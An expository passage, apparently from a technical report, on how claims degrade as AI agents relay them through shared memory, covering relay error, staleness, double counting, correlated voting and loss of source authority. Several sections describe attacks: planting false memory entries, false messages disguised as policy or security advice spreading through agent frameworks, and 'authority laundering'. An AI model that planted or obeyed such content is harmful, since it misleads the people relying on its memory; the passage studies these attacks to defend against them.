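For *m* = 2 this is the yes-or-no formula. As *m* grows it approaches *p*ⁿ, because a second error will hardly ever restore the original value by chance. With 95% fidelity and five hops, the final value is correct 79.5% of the time with two possible values, 77.6% with ten, and about 77.4% with very many. The number of possible values therefore makes little difference.

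The number of different false reports a witness could give makes a big difference to what a reader should believe. In Laplace's *Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, a witness who tells the truth nine times out of ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn containing 1,000 numbers. The announcement raises the probability that 79 was drawn from 1 in 1,000 to 9/10. If the urn instead holds 999 black balls and one white ball, and the same witness announces that the white ball was drawn, the probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to only 9/1,008, less than 1%. This is because a witness who lies about a black ball can only say "white", while one who lies about a number other than 79 has 999 false numbers to choose from and would name 79 only once in 999 times.

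*Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (McGrew, 2025) makes the same distinction. A claim that is improbable only because it is specific, like the result of a fair lottery, doesn't make the witness less credible. If an agent retrieves "returns within 17 days", it needn't be suspicious just because few suppliers have that exact limit, since a random error would rarely produce 17 either.

Language models' errors may not be random in this way. Laplace noted that a witness is more likely to mistake a ticket for a similar one, and he worked out a case in which the witness has a reason to prefer number 79. If the witness would name 79 one time in nine when lying, the probability that 79 was drawn falls from 90% to 7.5%. A model's habits could have the same effect. Suppose a model that loses the return period usually fills in 30 days because that period is common. Then "30 days" in a summary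 is weaker evidence than "17 days", even if the model preserves both numbers equally often.

### Why more rewriting cannot restore the evidence

A later agent might write a clearer and more confident version of a vague note. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, explains why this doesn't make the note better evidence. Let *X* be the supplier's actual rule, *Y* the buying agent's note, and *Z* a summary by an agent whose only knowledge of the rule comes from the note. Then

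*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

*I* stands for mutual information, the average amount you learn about one thing from another. The answer to a yes-or-no question with equal odds contains one bit. If each hop has 95% fidelity, a note carries about 0.71 bits of that answer after one hop and 0.27 after five. No method of summarising can increase that amount, however capable the model is.

The theorem holds only if *Z* depends on *X* through *Y* alone. An agent that reopens the help page, or knows something relevant from elsewhere, can correct the note. Liu's note writers could do the same when they had the full record of earlier attempts. A rewrite can also be easier to use than the original, as Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found with some intermediate summaries of medical abstracts, but it does this by helping the reader recover information that was already in the original.

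### Separating doubt from ignorance

A single probability can't distinguish an agent that has checked a source many times and found it right half the time from one that has never checked it. Both might give 0.5. Jøsang (2001) keeps these cases apart in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, which introduces a system called subjective logic. It represents an opinion about a claim with four numbers:

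ω = (*b*, *d*, *u*, *a*), where *b* + *d* + *u* = 1

Here *b* is belief that the claim is true, *d* is belief that it is false, *u* is uncertainty, and *a* is the base rate, the probability the agent would assume without any evidence. The overall probability is *b* + *au*, so the base rate fills in for whatever the agent doesn't know. If an agent has *r* observations in favour and *s* against, then

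*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

Suppose the returns agent has checked eight of the reporting agent's summaries and found seven correct. This gives it a belief of 0.7 in the reporting agent, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.2. Trust discounting combines this opinion of the reporter, (*b*ᴿ, *d*ᴿ, *u*ᴿ), with the reporter's own opinion of the claim:

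- belief: *b*ᴿ *b*
- disbelief: *b*ᴿ *d*
- uncertainty: *d*ᴿ + *u*ᴿ + *b*ᴿ *u*

If the reporting agent's opinion of the supplier's rule is (0.9, 0, 0.1) with a base rate of 0.5, the returns agent gets (0.63, 0, 0.37) and an overall probability of 0.815. After five hops with the same level of trust, belief falls to 0.15, uncertainty rises to 0.85, and the overall probability is 0.58. As in Laplace's formula, a long chain moves the probability back toward its starting value, but here the high uncertainty also shows that the 0.58 rests on very little evidence.

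In Laplace's formula, a reporter who is always wrong about yes-or-no claims is as useful as one who is always right, because you can believe the opposite of what they say. Under Jøsang's rule, distrusting a reporter leaves you uncertain about the claim. This seems more sensible for agents, since a careless summary is rarely the exact reverse of the truth.

Still, the discounting rule is a choice and doesn't follow from the laws of probability. HandWiki's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that discounts the evidence behind an opinion instead of the opinion itself. The reporting agent's opinion corresponds to 18 observations in favour and none against. If the returns agent counts each as 0.7 of an observation, the overall probability is 0.93 instead of 0.815. Developers should therefore test any such rule on claims with known answers before relying on its scores in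 a shared memory.

### How age adds doubt

Even a perfectly copied entry can become stale. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026), a system that decides when agents should recheck stored facts, models each fact as either still holding as recorded or not. A fact stops holding at a rate λ and returns to its recorded value at a rate μ. The return rate is necessary because some changes are temporary. For example, a supplier might ask for receipts only during a busy season.

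Let *q*(*t*) be the probability that an entry is stale after time *t*. Entries that still hold become stale at rate λ, and stale ones become correct again at rate μ, so

d*q*/d*t* = λ(1 − *q*) − μ*q*

If the entry was correct when the agent wrote it, *q*(0) = 0 and the solution is

*q*(*t*) = λ/(λ + μ) × (1 − *e*^(−(λ + μ)*t*))

At hypothetical rates of λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.005 a day, the recorded rule lasts 50 days on average before it changes, and a change lasts 200 days on average before the supplier returns to the recorded rule. The chance that the entry is stale is 2% after one day and 42% after 30. It passes 50% after about 39 days, and from then on an agent that knew these rates should assume the opposite of its note. The chance levels off at 80%, because in the long run the supplier follows the recorded rule a fifth of the time.

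An entry that contains several facts becomes stale faster, since one change makes it partly wrong. If two independent facts each have a 42% chance of being stale, the chance that at least one is stale is about 67%.

Engineers who study remote sensors have several measures of how old information is. The best known is the age of information, the time since the source produced the latest value that the reader has received. An agent should count age from when someone looked at the source, not from when someone wrote the entry. The reporting agent wrote its summary in April, but its information about the supplier came from March. If the memory stores only the date of the last edit, that information will look a month newer than it is.

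Cosandal and Ulukus (2026), in *How Far Back in Time a Digital Twin Reflects the State*, point out that this measure ignores how quickly the source changes, and they compare it with measures that account for whether the reader's information is correct. A month-old note about a company's country of registration is probably fine, while an hour-old note about a share price may not be.

Suppose a supplier shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 on 1 May, and then to 10 on 1 June. An agent believes the limit is 30 days until 5 June, when it receives a colleague's note saying the limit is 14. The colleague had checked the supplier's page on 10 May, so on 10 June the agent's information is 31 days old. Its "age of incorrect information", the time since its belief last matched the rule, is 40 days, because it has been wrong since 1 May. Its "age of staleness", a measure Cosandal and Ulukus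 introduce, is only nine days, because the 14-day limit it now believes was correct until 1 June.

An agent can calculate only the first of these figures itself, and only if the entry records when someone looked at the source. The others require knowledge of the actual rule, which the agent lacks. It can estimate its chance of being wrong from a rate of change, but it can't get that rate from a timestamp alone.

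### Fresh or firsthand?

Agents often have to choose between an old note of their own and a newer report from others. Suppose the returns agent once read the help page itself and recorded the rule accurately. It also finds a summary that comes from someone who read the page yesterday, but that has passed through five hops.

The summary is right if the chain preserved the value and the rule hasn't changed, or if the chain reversed the value and the rule has changed to match:

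0.795 × 0.980 + 0.205 × 0.020 ≈ 0.784

So the summary is right 78.4% of the time. The agent's own note has no relay error, so it can be wrong only if it is stale. Its chance of being stale stays below 21.6% until it is about 12.6 days old, so until then it is more reliable than the summary.

This break-even point depends heavily on the number of hops and how often the rules change. If the report had made only one hop, it would be right 93.2% of the time, and the agent's own note would be better for only 3.5 days. If suppliers changed their rules a tenth as often, the agent should prefer its own note to the five-hop report for almost four months. A short path to the source therefore matters more than a recent date for slow-changing facts, and less for fast-changing ones.

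These percentages are average rates of being right and don't account for the agent's prior. An agent that finds the report surprising should combine the percentage with its prior using Bayes' rule, as before. If it can open the help page again, it can check the report there instead.

### When a check is worth its cost

An agent should check an entry when the expected saving is greater than the cost. Laplace's *Essay* already has the general rule, which is to multiply each possible gain or loss by its probability and compare the results. If a check costs *C*, acting on a wrong entry costs *L*, and a check would always reveal the error, then checking pays when

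*qL* > *C*, or *q* > *C*/*L*

If acting on a stale entry is 10 times as bad as having to check it, the agent should check once the chance that the entry is stale exceeds 10%. At the rates above, this happens after 5.3 days. That period starts again after each successful check, so an agent that uses the rule regularly would have to look it up about every five days.

The threshold depends on what the agent is about to do. If a mistake would mean a loss of 1,000, as it might when the agent deletes records it can't recover, a check is worthwhile once the information is a little over an hour old. If one check serves four decisions that each risk a loss of 10, it is worthwhile once the chance that the information is stale passes 2.5%, after about 1.3 days.

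Relay errors also count towards the threshold for checking a claim. If each hop has 95% fidelity, a new yes-or-no claim has a 9.5% chance of being wrong after two hops and 13.6% after three. When acting on a wrong claim is 10 times as bad as having to check it, the threshold is 10%, so an agent that receives the claim after three hops should check it immediately.

An entry can also become too doubtful to be worth checking. Wu and colleagues express the value of a check as

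min{ *q* ℓ, (1 − *q*) *g* }

Here ℓ is the loss from using a stale entry and *g* is the benefit the agent misses if it stops using an entry that is still correct. Checking has almost no value when the entry is almost certainly correct or almost certainly stale, because the result is unlikely to change what the agent does. With ℓ = 10, *g* = 3 and an effort of 1 per check on the same scale, checking is worthwhile while the chance of staleness is between 10% and 67%, or from day 5 to about day 72. After that, the agent should stop using the entry unless it comes across new evidence without checking.

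### Where these calculations can go wrong

All of this assumes that errors are equally likely at every hop, which is rarely true. Laplace's formulas can handle different error rates because each hop contributes its own factor. Twenty hops with a fidelity of 99% leave a yes-or-no claim correct 83% of the time, but two hops with a fidelity of 80% leave it correct only 68% of the time. Some hops hardly change anything, like the later rounds of the translation chains that Mohamed and colleagues ran at the lowest temperature.

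Errors aren't independent either, especially if the same model writes every version. Suppose half of all claims are easy and never change, while the other half are hard and have a fidelity of 90%. The average is still 95%. After five hops, 83% of all claims are correct, which is better than the 79.5% from the formula, but only 66% of the hard ones are. An agent that relied on the average fidelity would be too confident about the hard claims. Mittal calls independence an idealisation because agents with similar training tend to fail on the same inputs.

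The yes-or-no formula also assumes that errors happen in both directions. Summaries often drop conditions and probably add them much less often. If each hop has a 5% chance of turning "accepts returns with conditions" into "accepts returns" and never does the reverse, errors never cancel, and 23% of conditional rules lose their conditions after five hops. An agent should therefore be more suspicious of an unconditional rule than of a conditional one that came through the same chain.

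An agent has to estimate *p*, λ and μ, often from little data. In the example, λ is 0.02 and the agent can wait 5.3 days before checking. It could wait 10.8 days if λ were 0.01, but only 2.7 if λ were 0.04. The rates may also change over time. If a supplier revises its terms every January, a note about them from late December is much less reliable than its age suggests.

A measure of fidelity also depends on whether it counts whole reports or single details. Hooper considered a report with six equally important details and a 5/6 chance of being completely correct. If at most one detail is wrong, the chance that any particular one is correct is 35/36. So an agent that writes five out of six summaries without errors may also get 97% of its statements right, and a developer who puts the wrong figure into the formula will get a very different result.

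The formulas don't protect against an attacker. Someone who plants a false entry can give it today's date and a short history, so the calculation would rate it as highly as a fresh, honest note. An attacker also chooses which claims to falsify, whereas *p* covers only accidental errors.

A hop count alone is a poor guide to how much an agent should trust an entry. In comparing spoken and written tradition, Hooper assumed that a story retold every 20 years loses half its certainty after 12 retellings, or 240 years. He assumed a much smaller loss for each written copy, with each copy lasting a century, so a text would take 70 copies and 7,000 years to lose as much. Under these assumptions, the text copied 70 times is as credible as the story retold 12 times, despite having nearly six times as many hops.

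The count also doesn't show whether any agent went back to the source. If the fourth agent in a chain opens the help page and corrects the entry, the errors of the first three no longer matter, and a reader should count hops and days from that point. To do this, the reader has to know which steps were exact copies, which were summaries and which included a new check of the page.

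## Does agreement among agents make a relayed claim more credible?

The calculations so far cover a claim relayed along a single path. In a shared memory, however, an agent often finds the same claim in several entries, which may have the same source.

### One page counted three times

Suppose a supplier's help page is four times as likely to state that returns don't need a receipt when that is the supplier's rule as when it isn't. An agent that starts from even odds should then put the odds of the claim being true at 4 to 1 after reading the page, a probability of 80%.

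Now three agents read the page, and each writes a note. A fourth agent that takes the notes for independent evidence will multiply their odds:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64

Counting the same page more than once gives the agent odds of 64 to 1, or 98.5% confidence. But the one page favours the claim by only 4 to 1. If 20% of suppliers accept such returns, the agent should be 50% confident, while double counting would make it 94% confident. An agent that checks every claim with more than a 10% chance of being wrong would then skip a check it needs.

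The extra notes do help protect against misreading. If each agent has a 95% chance of reporting the page correctly, a single note favours the claim by only about 3.3 to 1. Three matching notes from separate readings bring this to almost exactly 4 to 1. Even a hundred notes could not raise the ratio above that, since the page itself may be wrong. Copies of the first note would add nothing, as in Locke's example of writers who cite one witness.

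A shared store makes this hard to see, because the three notes have different authors, dates and wording. Similarity search tends to return them together, so a claim that agents have often paraphrased can fill the results. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents can store early errors as assumptions which "later reappear as apparent corroboration". Someone can also produce such agreement on purpose, for example by having a group of agents bid in an online auction so that a buyer believes the item is in demand. Li and colleagues argue that in both cases agreement should count only if independent evidence supports it.

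### When an agent's own claim comes back

An agent can also mistake a copy of its own claim for confirmation. Suppose the returns agent guesses that a supplier doesn't need receipts and writes that down. The reporting agent includes the guess in a summary, and the buying agent copies it into a list of frequent questions. The returns agent later finds the list, concludes that another agent has reached the same view, and marks its note "confirmed", and the next summary draws on that note.

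Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this kind of loop. A group of agents estimates an unknown number, such as a supplier's average delivery time. In every round, each agent takes a measurement of its own and reads other agents' current estimates. It weights each estimate by its precision, which grows with the number of measurements behind it. If **p** is the precision the agents have earned from their own measurements and **q** is the precision they claim after reading each other, then

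**q**ₜ₊₁ = **p**ₜ₊₁ + **W** **q**ₜ

**W** is the trust matrix. Its entry *w*ᵢⱼ is 0 if agent *i* ignores agent *j*, 1 if *i* accepts *j*'s claimed precision in full, and between 0 and 1 if *i* discounts that precision. The last term causes the double counting. Agent *j*'s estimate already includes what *j* learned from *i*, but *i* sees only the finished estimate and can't subtract its own contribution.

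After ten rounds, two agents that trust each other fully have made 20 measurements between them, but each claims the precision of 55 measurements. Their estimates still approach the true value, so the only harm is overconfidence. If they trusted each other slightly more, their estimates would settle on a wrong value.

The boundary depends on the spectral radius of the matrix, ρ(**W**), which is the long-run factor by which each trip around the links multiplies a quantity. If it is below 1, old evidence fades a little on each trip and the agents converge on the truth. If it is above 1, old evidence gains weight on each trip, so the earliest measurements, which have made the most trips, dominate the result, and no number of later measurements can correct it.

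Qiu and colleagues are mainly interested in one language model that learns from many people and advises them in turn. With *N* participants in total, the model trusting each person to degree λ₁ and each person trusting the model to degree λ₂, the group settles on a false value if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

With one model and 100 users, trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough for the group to go wrong. This happens when the number of users multiplied by the trust in each direction exceeds 1. If everyone treats what they hear as having an eighth of its claimed precision, the product is 100 × 0.125 × 0.125, or about 1.56, and the group still goes wrong. If trust falls to 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the group finds the truth.

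A memory that 100 agents write to and read from works like this too, with the consolidation process in place of the model. This is only an analogy, because real agents don't add up precisions and their trust may change. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each member less as a group grows, so a large *N* doesn't guarantee the result. They also simulated 100 agents based on GPT-4.1-Nano, which consulted a supposed expert that knew only the agents' opinions. In the run they show in detail, opinions that started in two camps were almost identical after 200 rounds. The topics were political opinions, so the simulation shows that such a loop can produce agreement but not that the agreement is false.

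New evidence from outside the loop has the opposite effect, and the model doesn't show which effect is stronger in practice. If the store recorded what each writer had read before writing, the returns agent could avoid the problem by disregarding everything that traces back to its own note.

### Agreement on old information

Agents can agree for a bad reason even when each has looked at the source itself. The economic theory paper *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026) describes "stale consensus", in which agents make similar forecasts because all their information is old.

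In the model, agents observe a changing quantity exactly but at different times. The quantity tends to drift back towards its long-run average. An agent with a recent observation forecasts something close to what it saw, while an agent with an old one forecasts something close to the average, because it knows its observation is now a poor guide to the current value. Two agents with old observations therefore make nearly the same forecast, even if they saw very different values.

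Let σ² be the variance of the quantity and φ the share of a deviation from the average that remains after one day. If one observation is *a* days old and another is *d* days older, then the expected squared difference between the forecasts is

σ²φ²ᵃ(1 − φ²ᵈ)

and the expected squared error of the fresher forecast is

σ²(1 − φ²ᵃ)

As *a* grows, the first expression falls to zero and the second rises to σ². For illustration, suppose a supplier's delivery time has a standard deviation of two days and φ is 0.9:

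| Age of the two observations | Typical difference between the forecasts | Typical error of the fresher forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 days | 1.6 days | none |
| 10 and 15 days | 0.6 days | 1.9 days |
| 30 and 35 days | 0.07 days | 2.0 days |

The agents agree most closely when they have the least information. By then, comparing the dates of their observations hardly helps, because a 30-day-old observation is almost as uninformative as a 35-day-old one.

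Agents' notes in a shared memory can agree and still be out of date. If one agent read a supplier's help page in March and another read it in April, and the supplier changed its rule in May, both notes still contain the old rule in June. The agents read the page separately and correctly, but their agreement is good evidence only of what the rule was in April.

### Counting related agents as one vote

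Agents can share errors without copying from each other, because two agents running on the same language model may misread a page in the same way. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) studies how to choose between conflicting answers when nobody knows which agents are reliable. Older methods estimate reliability from agreement. They give more weight to agents that often side with the majority, which moves the weighted majority further towards those agents' answers. This works well when agents are independent. In a test with 13 simulated independent agents, a standard method called Dawid–Skene found 99.2% of the right answers, compared with 97.8% for a simple majority vote. When agents are related, however, this approach gives more weight to the largest group that makes the same mistakes.

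Berti-Equille's remedy is to give each agent in a bloc of *k* related agents a weight of 1/*k*, so that the whole bloc has about one vote. In terms of odds, this means taking the *k*-th root of what each agent contributes. The three notes about the help page would each count for the cube root of 4, about 1.59, and together they would give

1.59 × 1.59 × 1.59 ≈ 4

The full method then estimates each agent's reliability over several rounds, but with fixed settings nearly all of the improvement came from the weights.

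Using the weights requires knowing which agents belong together. The easiest way to find out is to look up each agent's base model. If that isn't known, one can group agents that give the same answer unusually often, right or wrong. On one set of exam questions, this method recovered exactly the groups that shared a base model.

Agents can also be grouped by shared mistakes, which independent agents would rarely make, but this fails when a bloc of agents with a common origin is the majority. The method has to judge mistakes against the current consensus, which the bloc's answers define, so its members appear to make none and keep their full votes. Berti-Equille demonstrated this by adding simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answer to school science questions. Grouping by base model kept accuracy at about 86%. When the added agents didn't reveal their common origin, accuracy was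 about 72% with grouping by agreement and about 46% with grouping by shared mistakes.

The main test used 13 agents built on five small open models. Six agents ran on Llama 3.2 and correctly answered 43% to 49% of the questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. Four ran on Qwen 2.5 and got 76% to 83% right. On 160 questions, a majority vote was right 62.4% of the time. Dawid–Skene was right only 50.0% of the time because it chose the six Llama agents' most common answer on 98.8% of the questions. Giving each base model one vote raised accuracy to 71.6%. On 10,000 questions the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%.

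This result depends heavily on which agents are in the team. Berti-Equille repeated the comparison with thousands of smaller teams drawn at random from the same 13 agents. On MMLU, the discount beat a majority vote in 98% of teams whose largest bloc was weaker than the other agents, but did worse in 84% of teams whose largest bloc was the most accurate. Adding ten slightly altered copies of the best agent to the full team raised the majority vote's accuracy from 61.2% to 80.8%, while the discounted vote's stayed between 71% and 72%. The discount didn't help on questions about popular misconceptions.

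Berti-Equille found no way to tell from the answers alone whether the largest bloc was strong or weak. Using 20 known answers to pick the single best agent gave 80.5% on MMLU, compared with 71.1% for the discounted vote. This method also beat every way of combining answers on three of the four question sets. The ten copies had helped because the agent they came from was good, so giving that agent one heavily weighted vote would have used its knowledge more directly.

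The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions and models of at most 14 billion parameters. Entries in a shared memory can also be related in ways other than sharing a base model. If agents on three different models all read the same help page, grouping by base model would give them three full votes, although they have only one source. Two agents on the same model would share a vote even if one had read the contract and the other had phoned the supplier. A developer who adapts the method to memory entries should therefore group them by source first, then consider whether agents on the same model might have misread separate sources in the same way.

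### How one error can spread through a team

These methods assess how strongly agreement among a given set of entries supports a claim. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a false claim becomes widely shared, treating its spread somewhat like an infection. An agent counts as having adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or would fail without it, but not if it mentions the claim only to reject it.

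The model has three parts. In the communication graph *A*, *a*ᵢⱼ is 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output and 0 otherwise. The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent holding the claim passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, perhaps because it checks a fact or corrects itself.

If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* holds the claim in round *t*, then

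*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

The first term covers agents that already held the claim and kept it. In the second term, the product is the probability that none of the agents that *i* reads passes the claim on, so the square bracket is the probability that at least one does. Each additional agent that repeats the claim makes adoption more likely, even if they all got it from the same source, so the equation can count one source several times.

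When few agents hold the claim, the products of small probabilities hardly matter and the equation simplifies to

**s**(*t* + 1) ≈ ((1 − δ)*I* + β*A*) **s**(*t*)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves each agent's own probability unchanged. In the long run, each round multiplies the spread by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*), where ρ(*A*) is the spectral radius of the graph. The claim gains ground if this factor is greater than 1, which gives the condition

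βρ(*A*) > δ

In a group of five agents that all read each other, each agent reads four others, so ρ(*A*) is 4. Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.370 and δ at 0.025 for such a group. That makes βρ(*A*) 1.48, about 59 times δ, and the spread initially grows by a factor of about 2.5 per round. If one of the five agents starts with the claim, the full equation gives an expected share holding it of 49% after one round, 78% after two and 92% after three. Better recovery alone could not stop the growth, because even if every agent dropped the claim after each round (δ = 1), the others would initially pass it back faster than it disappeared. β would have to fall below 0.25 with perfect recovery, or below about 0.006 with the estimated recovery rate.

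The condition fails for a one-way chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. Nothing comes back to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) is zero and the condition predicts no amplification at any value of β. Yet in the five-agent chain that Xie and colleagues measured, β was 0.920 and the final share was 92%. They don't discuss this case, but the prediction fails because the spectral radius describes what happens after very many rounds, and the experiment had five. With δ at 0.005, the first agent's chance of still holding the claim would take about 138 rounds to halve. For a chain, it makes more sense to multiply the probabilities hop by hop. If each hop passes the claim on 92% of the time, the claim reaches the fifth agent on the first pass 72% of the time, and later rounds give it further chances.

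These estimates of β and δ come from a test in which the "claim" was a random code word, so they measure how reliably agents repeat a string. Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to records of false instructions spreading in six common software frameworks for teams of agents. In these frameworks, β ranged from 0.22 to 0.985, and the model fit the records less closely. The researchers describe the condition as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction.

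In another test on the six frameworks, with three or four agents each, researchers gave the first agent or the coordinator a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent in five frameworks came to rely on it, as did 89.2% in the sixth, a chain built with LangChain. Having a reviewer on the team did not prevent this. In the two frameworks where a coordinator passes all messages between the workers, an error that began with the coordinator reached every agent, but one that began with a worker reached only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. An agent that writes summaries for a whole team is in a similar position to the coordinator.

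Xie and colleagues propose a "genealogy layer", a program that intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into claims and compares them with a record of claims it has confirmed. It forwards claims that follow from the record and returns those that contradict it to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite them. Its treatment of the remaining claims depends on the setting. The fastest setting forwards them with a warning, a middle one verifies only those from influential agents such as summarisers, and the strictest verifies them all with a reference collection and a language model. The layer confirms a claim only by verifying it or by finding that it follows from confirmed claims. An unverified claim stays unverified even if three agents repeat it, so the layer avoids the 64-to-1 mistake.

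The researchers tested the layer on three frameworks with false messages, some of which were disguised as company policy or urgent security advice. On average, the final result avoided the false claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. But with the fastest setting, LangGraph avoided the false claim in only 58.3% of runs when the message was disguised as policy. The strictest setting used almost three times as many tokens per usable result as the fastest. When the layer could flag claims but not block them, only 3.1% of runs avoided the false claim.

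The layer slows the spread but does not stop it, by the researchers' own condition. In a team of four agents that all read each other, the fastest setting cut β from 0.26 to 0.05 but also brought the recovery rate δ to about zero, so βρ(*A*), at 0.15, was still greater than δ. The share of agents holding the claim at the end still fell from 76% to 17%, because at that rate the spread takes about five rounds to double. The same rate could matter much more on a longer job or in a memory that agents use for months. Another reason for caution is that Xie and colleagues built the reference collection themselves for their test tasks, and a retailer may have nothing comparable to check a supplier's rules against.

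### Why errors shrank in another experiment

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that passing text between agents mostly reduced errors. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an improved answer. The researchers split the answers into claims, scored each claim for lack of factual support, and matched it with the closest claim in the next answer.

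Of the classified changes, 54.6% either corrected a false claim (35.2%) or weakened it (19.4%). Another 21.3% left the false claim as it was, and 7.3% made it worse. In the three-agent chains, the average score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last.

Part of this improvement came from agents deleting 11.4% of the claims. They also introduced errors into another 3.8% that had been correct. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, and a single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the chain. The denominator for the 54.6% leaves out claims that stayed correct, because the classification has no category for them.

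The order of the models accounts for some of the rest. The published averages match only if GPT-5.3, which had the worst score for unsupported content, always came first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B, which had the best, always came last in the three-agent chains. A separate comparison of six orders helps distinguish the effect of model order from that of revision. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 finished at 0.326 or 0.338, still well below the 0.422 at the start of the main chains. About 60% of the fall therefore seems to come from the revision itself, and the rest from ending with a better model.

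This still contrasts with the results of Xie and colleagues, most likely because the later agents in the two experiments differed in what they could know. Three models that learned about photosynthesis in training can correct each other because each has evidence independent of the previous answer. But no model learned in training whether a particular company has moved its data source, so the later agents in that experiment had only the first agent's word for it, and the first agent had received the claim as an instruction.

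The other differences would also make errors more likely to persist in Xie and colleagues' experiment. Jamshidi and colleagues averaged over all the errors that the models made by themselves, many of which another model would be unlikely to share, whereas Xie and colleagues followed one error chosen to be plausible. Jamshidi and colleagues' chains were short and ran once, while several of Xie and colleagues' teams had loops in which a claim could return to agents that had already seen it. Jamshidi and colleagues also asked each agent to improve the previous answer, which invites corrections, but Xie and colleagues' agents had a task to finish and used the notice as background. When Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a plain message, with no appeal to policy or security, it rarely reached the final result, which is closer to what Jamshidi and colleagues found. Jamshidi and colleagues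 announce a test with deliberately inserted errors, which would have allowed a more direct comparison, but they don't give its results.

Agents can't check a supplier's returns policy from general knowledge, as they could a claim about photosynthesis. Like the new location of the moved data source, the policy has to be looked up. If five other agents review the returns agent's note and none of them opens the help page, they can do little more than improve the wording or point out that the rule is unusual.

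## What happens when a memory no longer shows its source?

An agent needs to know where an entry came from to judge whether it is true and what the agent may do with it. Suppose the retailer's shared memory contains the line "The retailer keeps receipts for 90 days". A consultant may have mentioned this in an email, a search tool may have found no older receipts in the archive, or the finance manager may have made it a rule. The line would have the same wording and could be true in all three cases, but only the manager's rule would permit an agent to delete a receipt on day 91.

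### When a claim gains authority it never had

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "authority collapse" for consolidation that keeps a claim but drops the source information that limited its use. It is "authority laundering" when an attacker exploits this, but authority collapse also happens by accident. The claim doesn't have to be false or contain an instruction.

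They give each claim one of three labels:

- *Authorized*: the user stated or endorsed it, so it can support facts about the user, preferences, decisions and instructions.
- *Attested*: a trusted source asserted it, which doesn't show what the user wants. A calendar tool can attest that a time slot is free, but that doesn't mean the user has decided to book it.
- *Unendorsed*: an agent may keep it as background, but needs the user's approval before basing a protected action on it.

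Let ℓ be the correct label for a claim and Π(ℓ) the set of uses it permits. If Π̂(*m*) is the set of uses that the stored memory *m* appears to permit, then consolidation has wrongly raised the claim's authority when

Π̂(*m*) ⊈ Π(ℓ)

The memory appears to permit something that the source did not. Each company has to decide which sources get which label, and the labels don't rank claims by how likely they are to be true.

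To measure how often this happens, Zhan and colleagues built a test called AuthMem-Bench from 50 customer-service conversations with airlines, shops and telecom companies. They added seven kinds of claim to each, which gave 350 pairs of conversations. The two versions in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but differ in the claim's source. In the first version of one pair, the user asks about a cancellation policy and mentions that their home city is Asterhaven. In the second, a third-party report in a tool's output gives the same city and the user never confirms it. A later request requires the city but doesn't state it. The agent should take it from memory in the first version but not in the second.

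Seven models each turned these conversations into memories using seven sets of instructions. Five sets were adapted from the memory products Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, and the researchers wrote the other two. All ran through a common interface, so the results apply to the instructions and models, not the complete products.

Of the 49 combinations, 48 wrongly raised a claim's authority at least once. On average, the memories raised the authority of 17.8% of the claims that the user had not endorsed, kept 8.2% with their limits intact, and left out the other 74.0%. So when the memories kept one of these claims, it gained authority about two times in three. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made these judgments. When two more models rechecked a large sample weighted towards difficult cases, the average rose only to 18.0%.

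The risk depended on the type of claim:

| Source of the claim | What it must not become | Kept in memory | Authority wrongly raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party report | A fact about the user | 54.6% | 39.1% |
| External procedure | A standing rule | 40.0% | 34.2% |
| Unendorsed claim | An operational fact | 21.3% | 16.6% |
| Mixture of user and tool evidence | An unqualified fact or rule | 19.3% | 16.0% |
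| Assistant's suggestion | A user's decision | 27.4% | 13.0% |
| External suggestion | A user's preference | 15.8% | 3.3% |
| Tool's observation | A user's intention | 3.4% | 2.4% |

The rate in the last row is low mostly because few observations survived. Of those that did, 70% gained authority. Omission also explains the only zero rate, which came from GPT-5.5 with an older set of Mem0 instructions. It left out all 350 unendorsed claims but kept 53% of those the user had stated. The instructions told the model to store only what came from the user or the assistant, and most of the unendorsed claims came from tools. That may be fine for a personal assistant, but the retailer's agents would lose everything they had read on suppliers' help pages, because no user said it.

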